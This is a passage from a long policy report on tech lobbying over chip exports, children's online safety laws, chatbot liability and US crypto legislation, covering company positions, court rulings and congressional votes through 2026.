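
By December 9 all three bills were in the House's final text, and Congress was on track to pass it within days. If it passed, Nvidia and AMD would lose on the same kind of bill that Nvidia had beaten a year earlier. They would keep some of what they had won from the administration, because the Commerce Department could still approve H200 sales case by case.

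### Do the companies' interests explain their positions?

Nvidia's positions closely match its business interests. It wants as many customers as possible, and open models create more of them because companies that download a model need chips to run it. Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open-weight models could increase Nvidia's sales. AMD has the same interests on a smaller scale. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that build on open models or release their own.

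Microsoft has sought both looser and tighter limits on chip exports, and both positions suit its business. In February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to loosen the limits that the AI Diffusion Rule would have put on data centers in many friendly countries. Nine months later it supported a bill that would have restricted Nvidia's foreign sales. Microsoft buys chips and rents them out around the world, so it gains from getting them before other buyers and from being free to install them abroad. Amazon has similar interests and also designs chips that compete with Nvidia's.

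Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the first signers sold access to a closed frontier model, which isn't quite true of Microsoft, since it sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. Meta is also a partial exception, because it signed the letter praising open models three months after withholding the weights of its own newest model. It may want to keep the option of releasing models without committing to do so.

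OpenAI is the clearest exception. It signed the letter even though it sells closed models that compete with Kimi K3, so a ban on Chinese open models would help it. It had suggested something similar to a ban in 2025. OpenAI also releases some open models, and developers who like open models are among its customers, but these interests seem smaller than the one it went against.

The chip controls Anthropic supports would also hold back Moonshot and its other Chinese competitors, and might leave more chips for American buyers. But in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei made his comparison with North Korea about two months after Nvidia agreed, in November 2025, to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. He was still asking for tighter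 chip controls in July 2026, a month after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models.

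## Liability and age checks for social platforms and chatbots

A company's products predict its position on children's online safety about as well as they predict its position on chip exports. Social platforms, app stores and chatbot makers disagree about who should pay when a service harms someone and who should have to check users' ages. These disputes overlap because a company that knows a user is 13 will find it harder to defend what it showed her.

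### Who should check a child's age

Meta wants Apple and Google to check ages in their app stores. Since 2023 it has campaigned for laws that would make the stores ask a parent before a young teenager downloads an app. X, Snap and Pinterest agree. Meta, X and Snap jointly welcomed Utah's app-store law in March 2025, and Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, called the need for a federal standard "urgent", according to The National Pulse's *Congress Pushes for Nationwide Internet Age Verification Plan* (2026). Such laws would spare these companies much of the cost of checking ages and let parents give consent in one place instead of dozens.

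Apple and Google want apps to carry more of the responsibility. In March 2025 Google accused Meta and others of trying to shift their duties onto app stores. It proposed that stores send an age signal only to apps that need one, and that those apps decide how to protect children. Google owns YouTube, which might benefit from app-store checks, but it has sided with its store. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, lobbied Congress in December 2025 for a bill that leaves more to parents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple’s Cook Presses Congress Over Child Online Safety Bill* (2025). MacRumors' *Tim Cook Goes to Washington to Fight App Store Age Verification Legislation* (2025) reported that he told lawmakers age checks should not require sensitive data such as birth certificates.

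The federal App Store Accountability Act, introduced in May 2025, takes Meta's approach. App stores with more than 5 million US users would have to verify each user's age category, link every minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for downloads. The bill would override state laws and would not let families sue, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Bill Study* (2026), a review of a similar Virginia proposal. Utah passed the first state law of this kind in 2025, and Louisiana, Texas and Alabama followed, while California and Colorado chose a different approach.

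If a 14-year-old in Texas wants Instagram and a weather app, the app store must place her in the 13-to-15 age band, and a guardian must approve every download, including the weather app (Stanciuc, 2026, *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*). From January 2027, the parent who sets up a 14-year-old's phone in California will enter her age, and nobody will have to verify it. The phone or app store will send Instagram her age range, and Meta will have to protect her accordingly, but she won't need permission for either app.

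Google and Meta supported the California bill. Apple already offers a similar tool, which shares a child's age range with an app if a parent allows it. Meta's support for both approaches suggests it mainly wants someone else to determine users' ages, since California's law still leaves the platform responsible for what happens once the age is known.

Apple and Google have so far done better than Meta in Congress. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the App Store Accountability Act by 26 to 23 in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But by June, House negotiators had left it out of their bipartisan package on children's safety.

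### Who pays the campaigners

Meta helps fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that wrote the model legislation behind the App Store Accountability Act. Bloomberg reported this in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the funding, according to Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*. A parent who initially liked the bill wrote in Deseret News (2025) that learning about Meta's money "changed everything".

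Apple has its own ally in ACT, a trade association that says it represents small app developers. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding. ACT ran a six-figure advertising campaign for the Parents Over Platforms Act, a rival bill based on age signals (ACT, 2026). When the House dropped the app-store bill, ACT welcomed the "abandonment of Meta's damaging App Store Accountability Act".

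Google and Meta also fund established child-safety groups. Google, through YouTube, supports the Family Online Safety Institute, ConnectSafely and the National PTA, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Google fund the kids groups they cite back at regulators*. Companies then quote friendly groups to regulators and Congress as evidence of expert support. Legislators who hear from a parents' coalition and a small-business association may in effect be hearing from Meta and Apple. The groups may still sincerely hold these views, and small developers would indeed have to handle children's data under Meta's bill.

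### Do the checks work?

Nobody yet knows whether either kind of law protects children. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services found that no state had produced evidence that its approach works, and that no app-store law requires anyone to collect the data needed to find out.

The best evidence comes from Australia, which barred children under 16 from major social platforms in December 2025. Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed adolescents before the ban and again three months into it, when more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms. In a separate survey of children who had stayed on, only 4 to 5 percent had used a VPN or similar tool to hide their location. Most had not needed to evade the ban, because the platforms had never identified their accounts as children's.

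The most common age check the Australian children encountered was a question asking their age. This casts doubt on California's approach, which also relies on an unverified age, though a parent entering it at setup may be more honest than a child. Stricter checks can expose users' personal data. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had obtained images of identity documents for about 70,000 accounts from an outside company that handled age checks. Users had submitted the images to appeal decisions about their age.

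App-store laws also have many gaps. A child whose parent refuses Instagram can usually open it in a web browser. Developers set their own age ratings by filling in a questionnaire, and they have a reason to aim low because a higher rating means fewer customers. Parents may start approving requests without reading them. Only 47 percent of parents in a 2025 study used the controls that smartphones already offer.

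The Virginia reviewers suggested requiring consent only for purchases and for apps rated above the child's age. This would only partly address Apple's complaint that the laws require collecting sensitive data even from someone who just wants the weather forecast, because the store would still have to establish everyone's age.

### The First Amendment cases

Opponents of age-check laws argue that they make adults give up privacy to read lawful material and stop minors from seeing speech they have a constitutional right to see. NetChoice, whose members have included Meta, Google, Snap, Pinterest, Reddit and X, has made this argument against social media laws in many states. Courts permanently blocked age-check laws in Arkansas and Ohio in the spring of 2025, but NetChoice then began to lose. In August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law during an appeal, although Justice Brett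 Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce its limits on accounts for younger teenagers.

The main case over app-store age checks is in Texas, where CCIA and a student group sued to overturn the state's law. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked the law a week before it was due to take effect. The judge compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. Meta campaigns for this kind of law, but its dues help fund CCIA.

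In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Texas enforce the law while the case continues. The court reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Courts give commercial speech less protection, so Texas needed to show only a "reasonable fit" between its rules and its goal. The judges added that a child who downloads an app accepts a contract that sometimes waives the right to sue. They also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court ruling that makes it hard to strike down a whole law when many of its uses may be valid.

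The point about contracts is sound and explains why a parent might reasonably have a say. The rest of the reasoning is too broad, because it would also apply to bookstores, which sell things too, yet courts fully protect the books. In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, Goldman, who opposes all online age mandates, also criticised the court for first lifting the block without giving reasons.

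Supporters think the law is shifting in their favor. Thayer (2025) told a House committee that the Supreme Court was "creating a clearer pathway" for such bills. In June 2025 the Court had upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages. States may keep pornography from minors, however, and most apps contain none. The American Principles Project, a conservative group, called the appeals court's decision a victory for parental rights in *Court Clears Path for Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2026).

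On July 6, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to intervene in the case over Texas's app store law, disappointing the law's opponents, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026). Its one-sentence order did not address whether the law is constitutional. In August, the appeals court heard argument on whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall, and appeared to be considering sending the case back to the trial judge, according to *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026).

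### Section 230

Under Section 230, passed in 1996, an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not Meta. The law also protects services that remove posts in good faith.

Companies argue that without this protection they would have to delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit, since they can't check billions of posts. Small forums would suffer most because they can't afford to defend themselves. Section 230 also covers users, and Reddit told the Supreme Court in 2023 that its volunteer moderators depend on it.

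Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in December 2025 that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law, which would force companies to negotiate a replacement. Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly proposed a narrower change that would let people sue large platforms for injuries that their recommendation algorithms foreseeably cause. Many bereaved parents want Congress to go further. Norring (2026), a parent, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Section 230 is why companies think they may "trade in our children's lives".

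The platforms' First Amendment argument has also made it harder for them to claim Section 230 protection for the same feeds. In *Moody*, NetChoice persuaded most of the justices that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in a feed. In August 2024, a federal appeals court reasoned that recommendations are therefore TikTok's own speech, in a case about a girl who died after the app recommended a "blackout challenge" video. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech, so the family could sue. Other courts have disagreed with that reasoning.

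### The 2026 verdicts

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of a product instead of what people post on it. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google over features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, which she said had addicted her as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. Lanier (2026), one of her lawyers, called hers the first social media addiction case that an American jury had decided. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about children's safety.

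Meta can afford both sums, and it said it would appeal. But thousands of similar claims were pending, and the Los Angeles jury had seen internal documents in which executives discussed harms to children, according to press coverage cited by Leary (2026), a law professor. Norring also valued lawsuits because a court can force a company to hand over its records.

The verdicts' effect on lobbying is harder to establish. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) connected them to the $20 million that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent on federal lobbying between January and March. Only six days of that quarter were left after the Los Angeles verdict, so the verdict can't explain much of the spending. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Mark Zuckerberg meeting the Senate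 majority leader, John Thune, on March 26, the day after the verdict, but the caption doesn't indicate what they discussed.

The verdicts more plausibly changed what companies wanted from Congress. When juries can decide case by case that a product is negligently designed, a company has more reason to want a federal law that defines its duties to children, as long as they are mild.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

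The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, would give platforms a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain foreseeable harms to minors. Its sponsors are Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

Smaller platforms broke with Meta and Google early over KOSA. Snap endorsed it in January 2024, and X backed it that December after negotiating changes to the text. TikTok's chief executive told senators in 2024 that his company could support it with some changes. Yet Snap and X have both belonged to NetChoice, which fought the bill.

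Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA on June 16, 2026, joining Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest, according to *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026) by Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposes the bill. Days earlier, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was offering to support KOSA and federal age verification if Congress overrode state AI laws. Meta had lobbied for preemption and app-store age checks, so accepting KOSA could have helped it gain two laws it wanted.

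The House instead passed its own package, the KIDS Act, on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. It contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care. It requires "reasonable policies" on harms that include sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). If an app kept showing diet videos to a girl with an eating disorder, KOSA's duty of care would require the company to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm, while the House bill probably would not.

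Mary Graw Leary told a briefing that the House bill would shield companies in court. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the final text, replied that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and expressly let states pass their own duty of care. The late changes support his claim, because an earlier version would have overridden stricter state laws. But a company could still show a jury that it had followed the federal rules, and jurors might give that some weight.

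Civil-liberties groups object to both bills. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that the government may punish people who misuse a service but may not redesign the services everyone uses to speak. The House bill does not explicitly require age checks, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would still demand identity documents or face scans because they would be liable for users they know to be minors. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that David Inserra of the Cato Institute said KOSA would let the government define protected speech as dangerous.

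These objections matter more for some harms than for others. A platform can act against drug dealers without removing much lawful speech, but it is much harder to tell which posts about depression make a teenager worse and which help her, so a cautious company might hide them all. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also fears that officials could use the law against LGBTQ+ young people (*Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). Blackburn and Blumenthal present the duty of care as protection from dangers such as online predators (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that parents who have lost children pressed the Senate to pass KOSA with that duty intact.

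The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA without dissent on August 5. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026), Blackburn said that 75 senators backed it. That is more than enough to overcome a filibuster, but when Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the request by objecting. In October members of both chambers still called the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was also trying to add a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts.

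### Chatbots

Section 230 is hard to apply to chatbots. It protects a company from liability for information that someone else provides, but not if the company is even partly responsible for creating that information. The protection might cover a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word, but when a chatbot writes a suicide note for a teenager, the text is new, and the company that trained it has a weak claim that someone else was the author. The company could argue that the user's prompts shaped the reply, or that the model learned from other people's writing, but neither makes the user the author of the whole text.

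OpenAI has argued both for and against applying Section 230 to AI. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued OpenAI over his death, and in November the company's lawyers argued that Section 230 blocked the claims.

Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, instead argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what its chatbots write. It was defending a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old in Florida who had killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. The companies settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled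 on the question.

Meanwhile, states began to legislate. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed a California law that requires companion chatbots to respond safely to talk of suicide and lets injured users sue. He vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering such chatbots to children unless they could show that the chatbots would not foreseeably encourage self-harm. TechNet, whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, fought the stricter bill, as did CCIA. Newsom said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors, which was also the industry's main complaint.

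OpenAI then filed a California ballot measure on chatbots to compete with one proposed by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In January 2026 the two organizations agreed on a joint measure that would require companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop targeting advertisements at children. OpenAI was already introducing age estimation in ChatGPT, so that requirement would have demanded little change from the company.

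In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. A day later, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, so a federal ban would now mostly constrain its competitors. Meta has relied more on voluntary measures. It promised parental controls for AI characters, then suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026.

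Congress has found it easier to agree on rules for chatbots than on rules for social media feeds. The House package would stop chatbots from posing as doctors or therapists, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, which would require minors to get a parent's consent to open an account and companies to refer suicidal children to crisis services. Liu reported that Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed over how long a chatbot should remember a child's conversations. Cruz thought a long memory could help with tasks such as learning a language, while Cantwell considered unlimited memory a risk.

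The committee also unanimously approved Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors through chatbots. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) shows that privacy advocates support some child-safety bills. The group had endorsed this one from the start, but regretted that senators had removed the clause letting families sue. Without that clause, families would have to rely on regulators to enforce the new rules, or bring the same kinds of product and negligence claims they bring now.

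## Stablecoins and the rules for crypto markets

Social platforms mostly lobby to keep new legal duties light, whereas crypto companies have asked Congress for years to regulate them, but want a say in which agency does it. In July 2025 Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry had sought. The industry wanted the market structure bill more, because it would have set the rules for trading most other tokens, but the Senate blocked it in September 2026.

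### Securities and commodities

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stocks, bonds and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and similar contracts on commodities such as wheat, oil and gold. No federal statute classifies most crypto tokens as securities or commodities, so courts rely on a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. A Florida company had sold strips of orange grove with contracts to tend the trees, mostly to buyers who lived elsewhere and did not want to farm. The Court held that a deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

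Suppose a startup sells tokens to pay for building a network on which people will rent out spare disk space. The buyers hope the startup's success will raise the token's price, so the sale looks like a securities sale. Five years later, the startup has closed, thousands of independent computers run the network, and customers use the same tokens to pay for storage. The token now looks more like a commodity. Crypto companies argue that the law needs a clear way for a token to change category. In 2023, a federal judge ruled that Ripple had broken securities law when it sold its XRP token to institutions under contract, but not when it sold XRP to anonymous buyers on exchanges.

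A lot of money depends on whether a token is a security or a commodity. A company that issues a security must normally register it with the SEC and publish audited accounts, and an exchange that lists it must also register. Securities firms usually separate jobs that Coinbase combines, such as running the exchange, acting as the customer's broker and settling trades. The SEC sued Coinbase in 2023 for doing all three without registering, then dropped the case a month after Trump took office. If a token is a commodity, the CFTC can punish fraud and manipulation in trades for immediate delivery, but it can't inspect the exchange's books or make it register.

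The CLARITY Act, the main market structure bill, would have split oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with most of it going to the CFTC, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). In 2024 the SEC had roughly 5,000 employees and the CFTC about 700. Critics told NPR that the industry chose the smaller agency to avoid close scrutiny, which executives denied. The executives may sincerely want rules, but they had good reason to expect the CFTC's rules to cost them less.

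### The GENIUS Act

Congress dealt first with stablecoins, which raise a simpler problem. An issuer takes a customer's dollar, gives her a token and invests the dollar. If the investment loses value, or customers fear it has, they may all ask for their money back at once.

Trump signed the GENIUS Act on July 18, 2025. The act allows only licensed companies to issue stablecoins in the United States and requires them to back each one with a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term Treasury bills. Issuers must report monthly on these reserves, redeem tokens for dollars and check for money laundering. If an issuer fails, holders have a claim on the reserves ahead of other creditors. Issuers with less than $10 billion in stablecoins may choose a state supervisor. Under the act, these tokens are neither securities nor commodities, and issuers may not pay interest to holders.

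Coinbase, Circle, Andreessen Horowitz and the Blockchain Association all lobbied for the law. Circle stood to gain in particular because it already kept the required kind of reserves. Its larger rival Tether, based in El Salvador, held some of its reserves in Bitcoin and gold, which the law doesn't allow. Tether kept its main coin for markets outside the United States and launched a separate American one in January 2026.

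Banks were divided over the stablecoin bill. CU Times (2025) reported that America's Credit Unions praised the Senate for passing a "clean" bill, and that the main association of community banks thanked senators for addressing its worries about losing deposits. But American Banker's *Stablecoin legislation heads to Trump's desk* reported that community banks still lobbied against parts of the bill, while some of the largest banks considered issuing stablecoins themselves. Like many critics of the AI bills, state bank supervisors objected that federal law would preempt state powers.

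The Senate's first motion to begin debate on the bill failed 48 to 49 on May 8, 2025, because Democrats were uneasy about the Trump family's crypto businesses, according to American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, had 18 co-sponsors for a separate bill restricting officials' involvement in stablecoins. Two Republicans also voted no, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, who complained that the stablecoin bill would let Big Tech companies issue their own coins, according to Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025).

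Negotiators then added limits on technology companies, and less than two weeks later enough Democrats agreed to proceed. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 30 in June. Crypto researcher Molly White counted 18 Democrats in favor. The House passed it 308 to 122 in July, with 102 Democrats in favor. The final act bars members of Congress and senior officials, but not the president, from issuing stablecoins. Crypto lobbyists could reasonably conclude that many Democrats would vote for a crypto bill even while objecting to Trump's profits.

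### Coinbase stops the Senate bill

The House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 to 134 on the same day as the stablecoin bill, with 78 Democrats in favor, according to COIN360 (2026). In the Senate, the bill needed approval from both the Banking Committee, which oversees the SEC, and the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC because futures trading began with farm products.

The Banking Committee planned to vote on January 15, 2026. The evening before, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company could not support the draft. He objected that it would in effect ban trading in tokenised shares, give the government too much access to people's financial records, weaken the CFTC and let banks shut down rewards on stablecoins. "We'd rather have no bill than a bad bill," he wrote. Within hours the chairman, Tim Scott, postponed the vote.

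Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz publicly urged the committee to carry on. Their different reactions make sense, since crypto companies earn money in different ways and wanted different things from the bill:

| Company or group | How it earns money or operates | What it most needed from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Runs an exchange and shares the interest on Circle's reserves | Freedom to pay rewards and list many kinds of token |
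| Circle | Issues USDC, the second-largest stablecoin | Federal rules that make banks and businesses trust its coin |
| Tether | Issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, mostly used abroad | A route for foreign issuers into the US market |
| Ripple | Sells payment services and holds billions of dollars of XRP | A statute under which XRP is not a security |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in startups that issue tokens | A legal way for startups to sell tokens |
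| Decentralised-finance groups | Represent people who write trading and lending software | Protection for developers who never hold customers' money |

Ripple could accept a limit on rewards in exchange for certainty about XRP. Tether keeps the interest on its reserves instead of sharing it with holders, so a limit would cost it little and might hurt a competitor. Circle's position was more awkward because it relies on Coinbase to distribute its coin. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, defended rewards in January and dismissed the idea that they would cause bank runs. Andreessen Horowitz invested early in Coinbase, but it also owns stakes in many companies that had been waiting years for rules on selling tokens.

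Schwartz (2026) reported that the Agriculture Committee approved its part of the bill on January 29 with only Republican votes. The White House brought bankers and crypto executives together to negotiate over rewards. In early May, Senators Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, published a compromise.

The Banking Committee approved the bill on May 14 by 15 to 9. Alsobrooks and Ruben Gallego of Arizona were the only Democrats in favor, but Long (2026) of Reuters still called the vote "a huge win for the crypto sector". By September Coinbase was again lobbying for the bill. Its vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, told NPR that the bill was the industry's best opportunity ever. Coinbase had preserved some room for rewards, but the bill had been delayed by four months and the midterm elections were now approaching. The delay also hurt Ripple and the other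 companies that had wanted to proceed in January.

### Rewards on stablecoins

The GENIUS Act bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest but does not mention exchanges. Circle can therefore share the interest on its reserves with Coinbase, and Coinbase can pay its customers a "reward" for holding Circle's coin. Bankers call this a loophole. Coinbase replies that Congress chose to restrict only issuers.

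Suppose Treasury bills pay 4 percent a year, and a customer has $10,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1 percent, or $10 a year. She moves the money into USDC on Coinbase, which offers a 3.5 percent reward. Circle invests the $10,000 in Treasury bills and earns $400 a year. Under its agreement with Circle, Coinbase receives nearly all the interest on coins that its customers keep on its platform, so it gets about $400, pays the customer $350 and keeps about $50.

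Her bank must now replace a deposit that cost it $10 a year. If it borrows the same amount at 4 percent, it pays $400 a year, $390 more than before. The customer gains $340 and Coinbase $50, which together equal the bank's loss. A small bank with $500 million in deposits that lost 5 percent of them on these terms would be $975,000 a year worse off, perhaps a fifth of its profit.

If Congress banned the reward, Coinbase would keep the full $400 as long as the customer kept her coins. But she would have little reason to keep them, and Coinbase would earn nothing once she sold. Coinbase wants to pay rewards because they attract balances. Stablecoins brought it about $900 million of revenue in 2024.

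Banks argue that they lend out deposits, so farmers and small firms will find it harder to borrow if deposits leave. They seldom mention their own profits. Community banks make 60 percent of the country's small-business loans and 80 percent of the banking industry's farm loans, according to a statement in American Banker's *Senate forges ahead with bipartisan stablecoin bill*. The argument is stronger for small banks than for banks as a whole. When Circle buys a Treasury bill, the seller puts the money in some bank, so most of it returns to the banking system, though probably not to the small-town bank that lost it. That bank could also keep its depositors by paying them more interest, which would benefit them, but it would have to accept a lower profit or charge its borrowers more.

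The Tillis-Alsobrooks compromise banned any reward "economically or functionally equivalent" to interest on a bank deposit, Banking Dive reported. Exchanges could still reward customers for using stablecoins in payments and other activities, according to Roll Call. The bill would clearly have forbidden the 3.5 percent in the example and allowed a $5 rebate for paying rent in USDC. It would have been harder to classify a loyalty scheme that required one small payment a month and based the reward on the customer's balance.

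Banks wanted to stop schemes like that. Six of their associations, representing both large and community banks, supported a federal framework for crypto but asked senators to tighten the ban, according to FindKnowDo's *Associations React to Senate Banking Committee Vote to Advance the Clarity Act*. Democratic senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Tina Smith of Minnesota offered an amendment to do so, but Scott refused to let the committee vote on it.

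American Banker's *Bank-approved yield language teeters as Senate weighs CLARITY* explains why senators were happy to avoid the question. Crypto companies were spending more on elections than any other industry, and community banks had influence in almost every town. A recorded vote would have forced Republicans to offend one or the other. But Scott's decision left community banks with a reason to fight the whole bill. Hawley said in August that he would oppose it unless it protected community banks better, because his office was getting so many complaints from farmers and bankers (*Benzinga's Josh Hawley Becomes First Republican To Oppose CLARITY Act (2026)*).

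The bill's failure left the banks with a poor result on rewards, because the GENIUS Act's narrower ban remains in force. Coinbase can keep paying rewards to customers unless regulators interpret that ban to cover exchanges.

### Developers of decentralised finance

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is software that lets people trade or lend crypto without a company holding their money. Banks and exchanges must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, but a developer of DeFi software may have no customers in the usual sense, since anyone can run the software and the developer may be unable to shut it down.

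In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, who helped create Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The program mixes people's crypto to hide where it came from, and North Korean hackers had used it. The jury could not agree on two other, more serious charges. Many developers took the verdict as a threat to anyone who publishes financial software. That month the DeFi Education Fund, a lobbying group, organised a letter to senators from more than 110 companies and groups, including Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories said they couldn't support a market structure bill without protection for developers.

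Under the House version of the CLARITY Act, a developer who never controls users' money would not be a money transmitter. The argument for this, much like the argument for open-weight AI models, is that it is unfair to hold a programmer responsible for what strangers do with software she can't take back. In January 2026 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Dick Durbin, its senior Democrat, objected that such language would weaken a law prosecutors use against money launderers.

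Whether the exemption is reasonable depends on who controls the software. A programmer who publishes code and then leaves the project has no power over it. But the founders of many DeFi projects can still change the program, run the website most people use to reach it, and collect fees. They could block known criminals from the website, even if those criminals could still use the underlying code directly. An exemption limited to people with no such power would protect the programmer but not these founders.

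This dispute probably did less to delay the bill in 2026 than the other two. Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed* attributes the months of delay after May mainly to rewards, ethics rules and the work of merging the two committees' texts.

### Officials' crypto holdings

Trump and his sons have several crypto businesses. A Trump-branded token went on sale three days before his inauguration in January 2025. The family also co-founded World Liberty Financial, which sells its own token and issues a stablecoin called USD1. Trump made $1.4 billion from crypto in 2025, according to *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill* (Sledge, 2026).

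In 2025 MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, used USD1 to buy a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance. If World Liberty kept $2 billion of reserves in Treasury bills at 4 percent, it would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the coins. That October Trump pardoned Binance's founder, who had pleaded guilty to failing to prevent money laundering. The White House denies any conflict of interest and points out that Trump's children manage his businesses. Nobody has shown that the purchase led to the pardon. But under the CLARITY Act the president would have appointed the regulators of an industry in which he had a large stake, and Democrats wanted the bill to address that conflict.

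Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, proposed barring the president, the vice-president and members of Congress from owning or taking part in crypto businesses. The Banking Committee rejected his amendment 13 to 11. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, argued that it was out of order and that the allegations against the Trump family were unproven (Coinspeaker, 2026). But a conflict-of-interest rule is meant to remove the opportunity for bribery, so it doesn't depend on proof that anyone has taken a bribe.

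By the summer, senators were negotiating over enforcement as well as the rules themselves. American Banker described a disagreement over whether Trump's own Justice Department could police his conflicts. According to Steptoe, one proposal would have let state prosecutors sue the department and crypto companies if they failed to enforce the ethics rules. Talks in July failed. The White House published new ethics language shortly before the September vote (The Contrarian, 2026, *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate*), but it won over no Democrats.

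### The vote of September 15

John Thune, the majority leader, called a vote on whether to begin debate, which required 60 votes. He described the bill as the "next logical step" after the GENIUS Act, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The motion failed 49 to 50. Every Democrat who voted opposed it, including Gallego and Alsobrooks, who had supported the bill in committee. Alsobrooks had co-written the section on rewards.

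Four Republicans also voted no: Hawley, Jerry Moran of Kansas, Susan Collins of Maine and Tillis. Tillis supported the bill but switched his vote so that he could ask the Senate to reconsider, which only a senator on the winning side may do. The other three cited the effect on lending by community banks, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026).

The bill could not have passed without Democratic votes, and the main obstacle to those was the ethics dispute over Trump's businesses. Even if all four Republicans had voted yes, the bill would have had 53 votes, seven short of the number it needed. Banks also "helped smother" the bill, as Roberts (2026) writes in *The crypto world braces for Elizabeth Warren's return. Has anything changed?*, and their arguments may have swayed some Democrats too.

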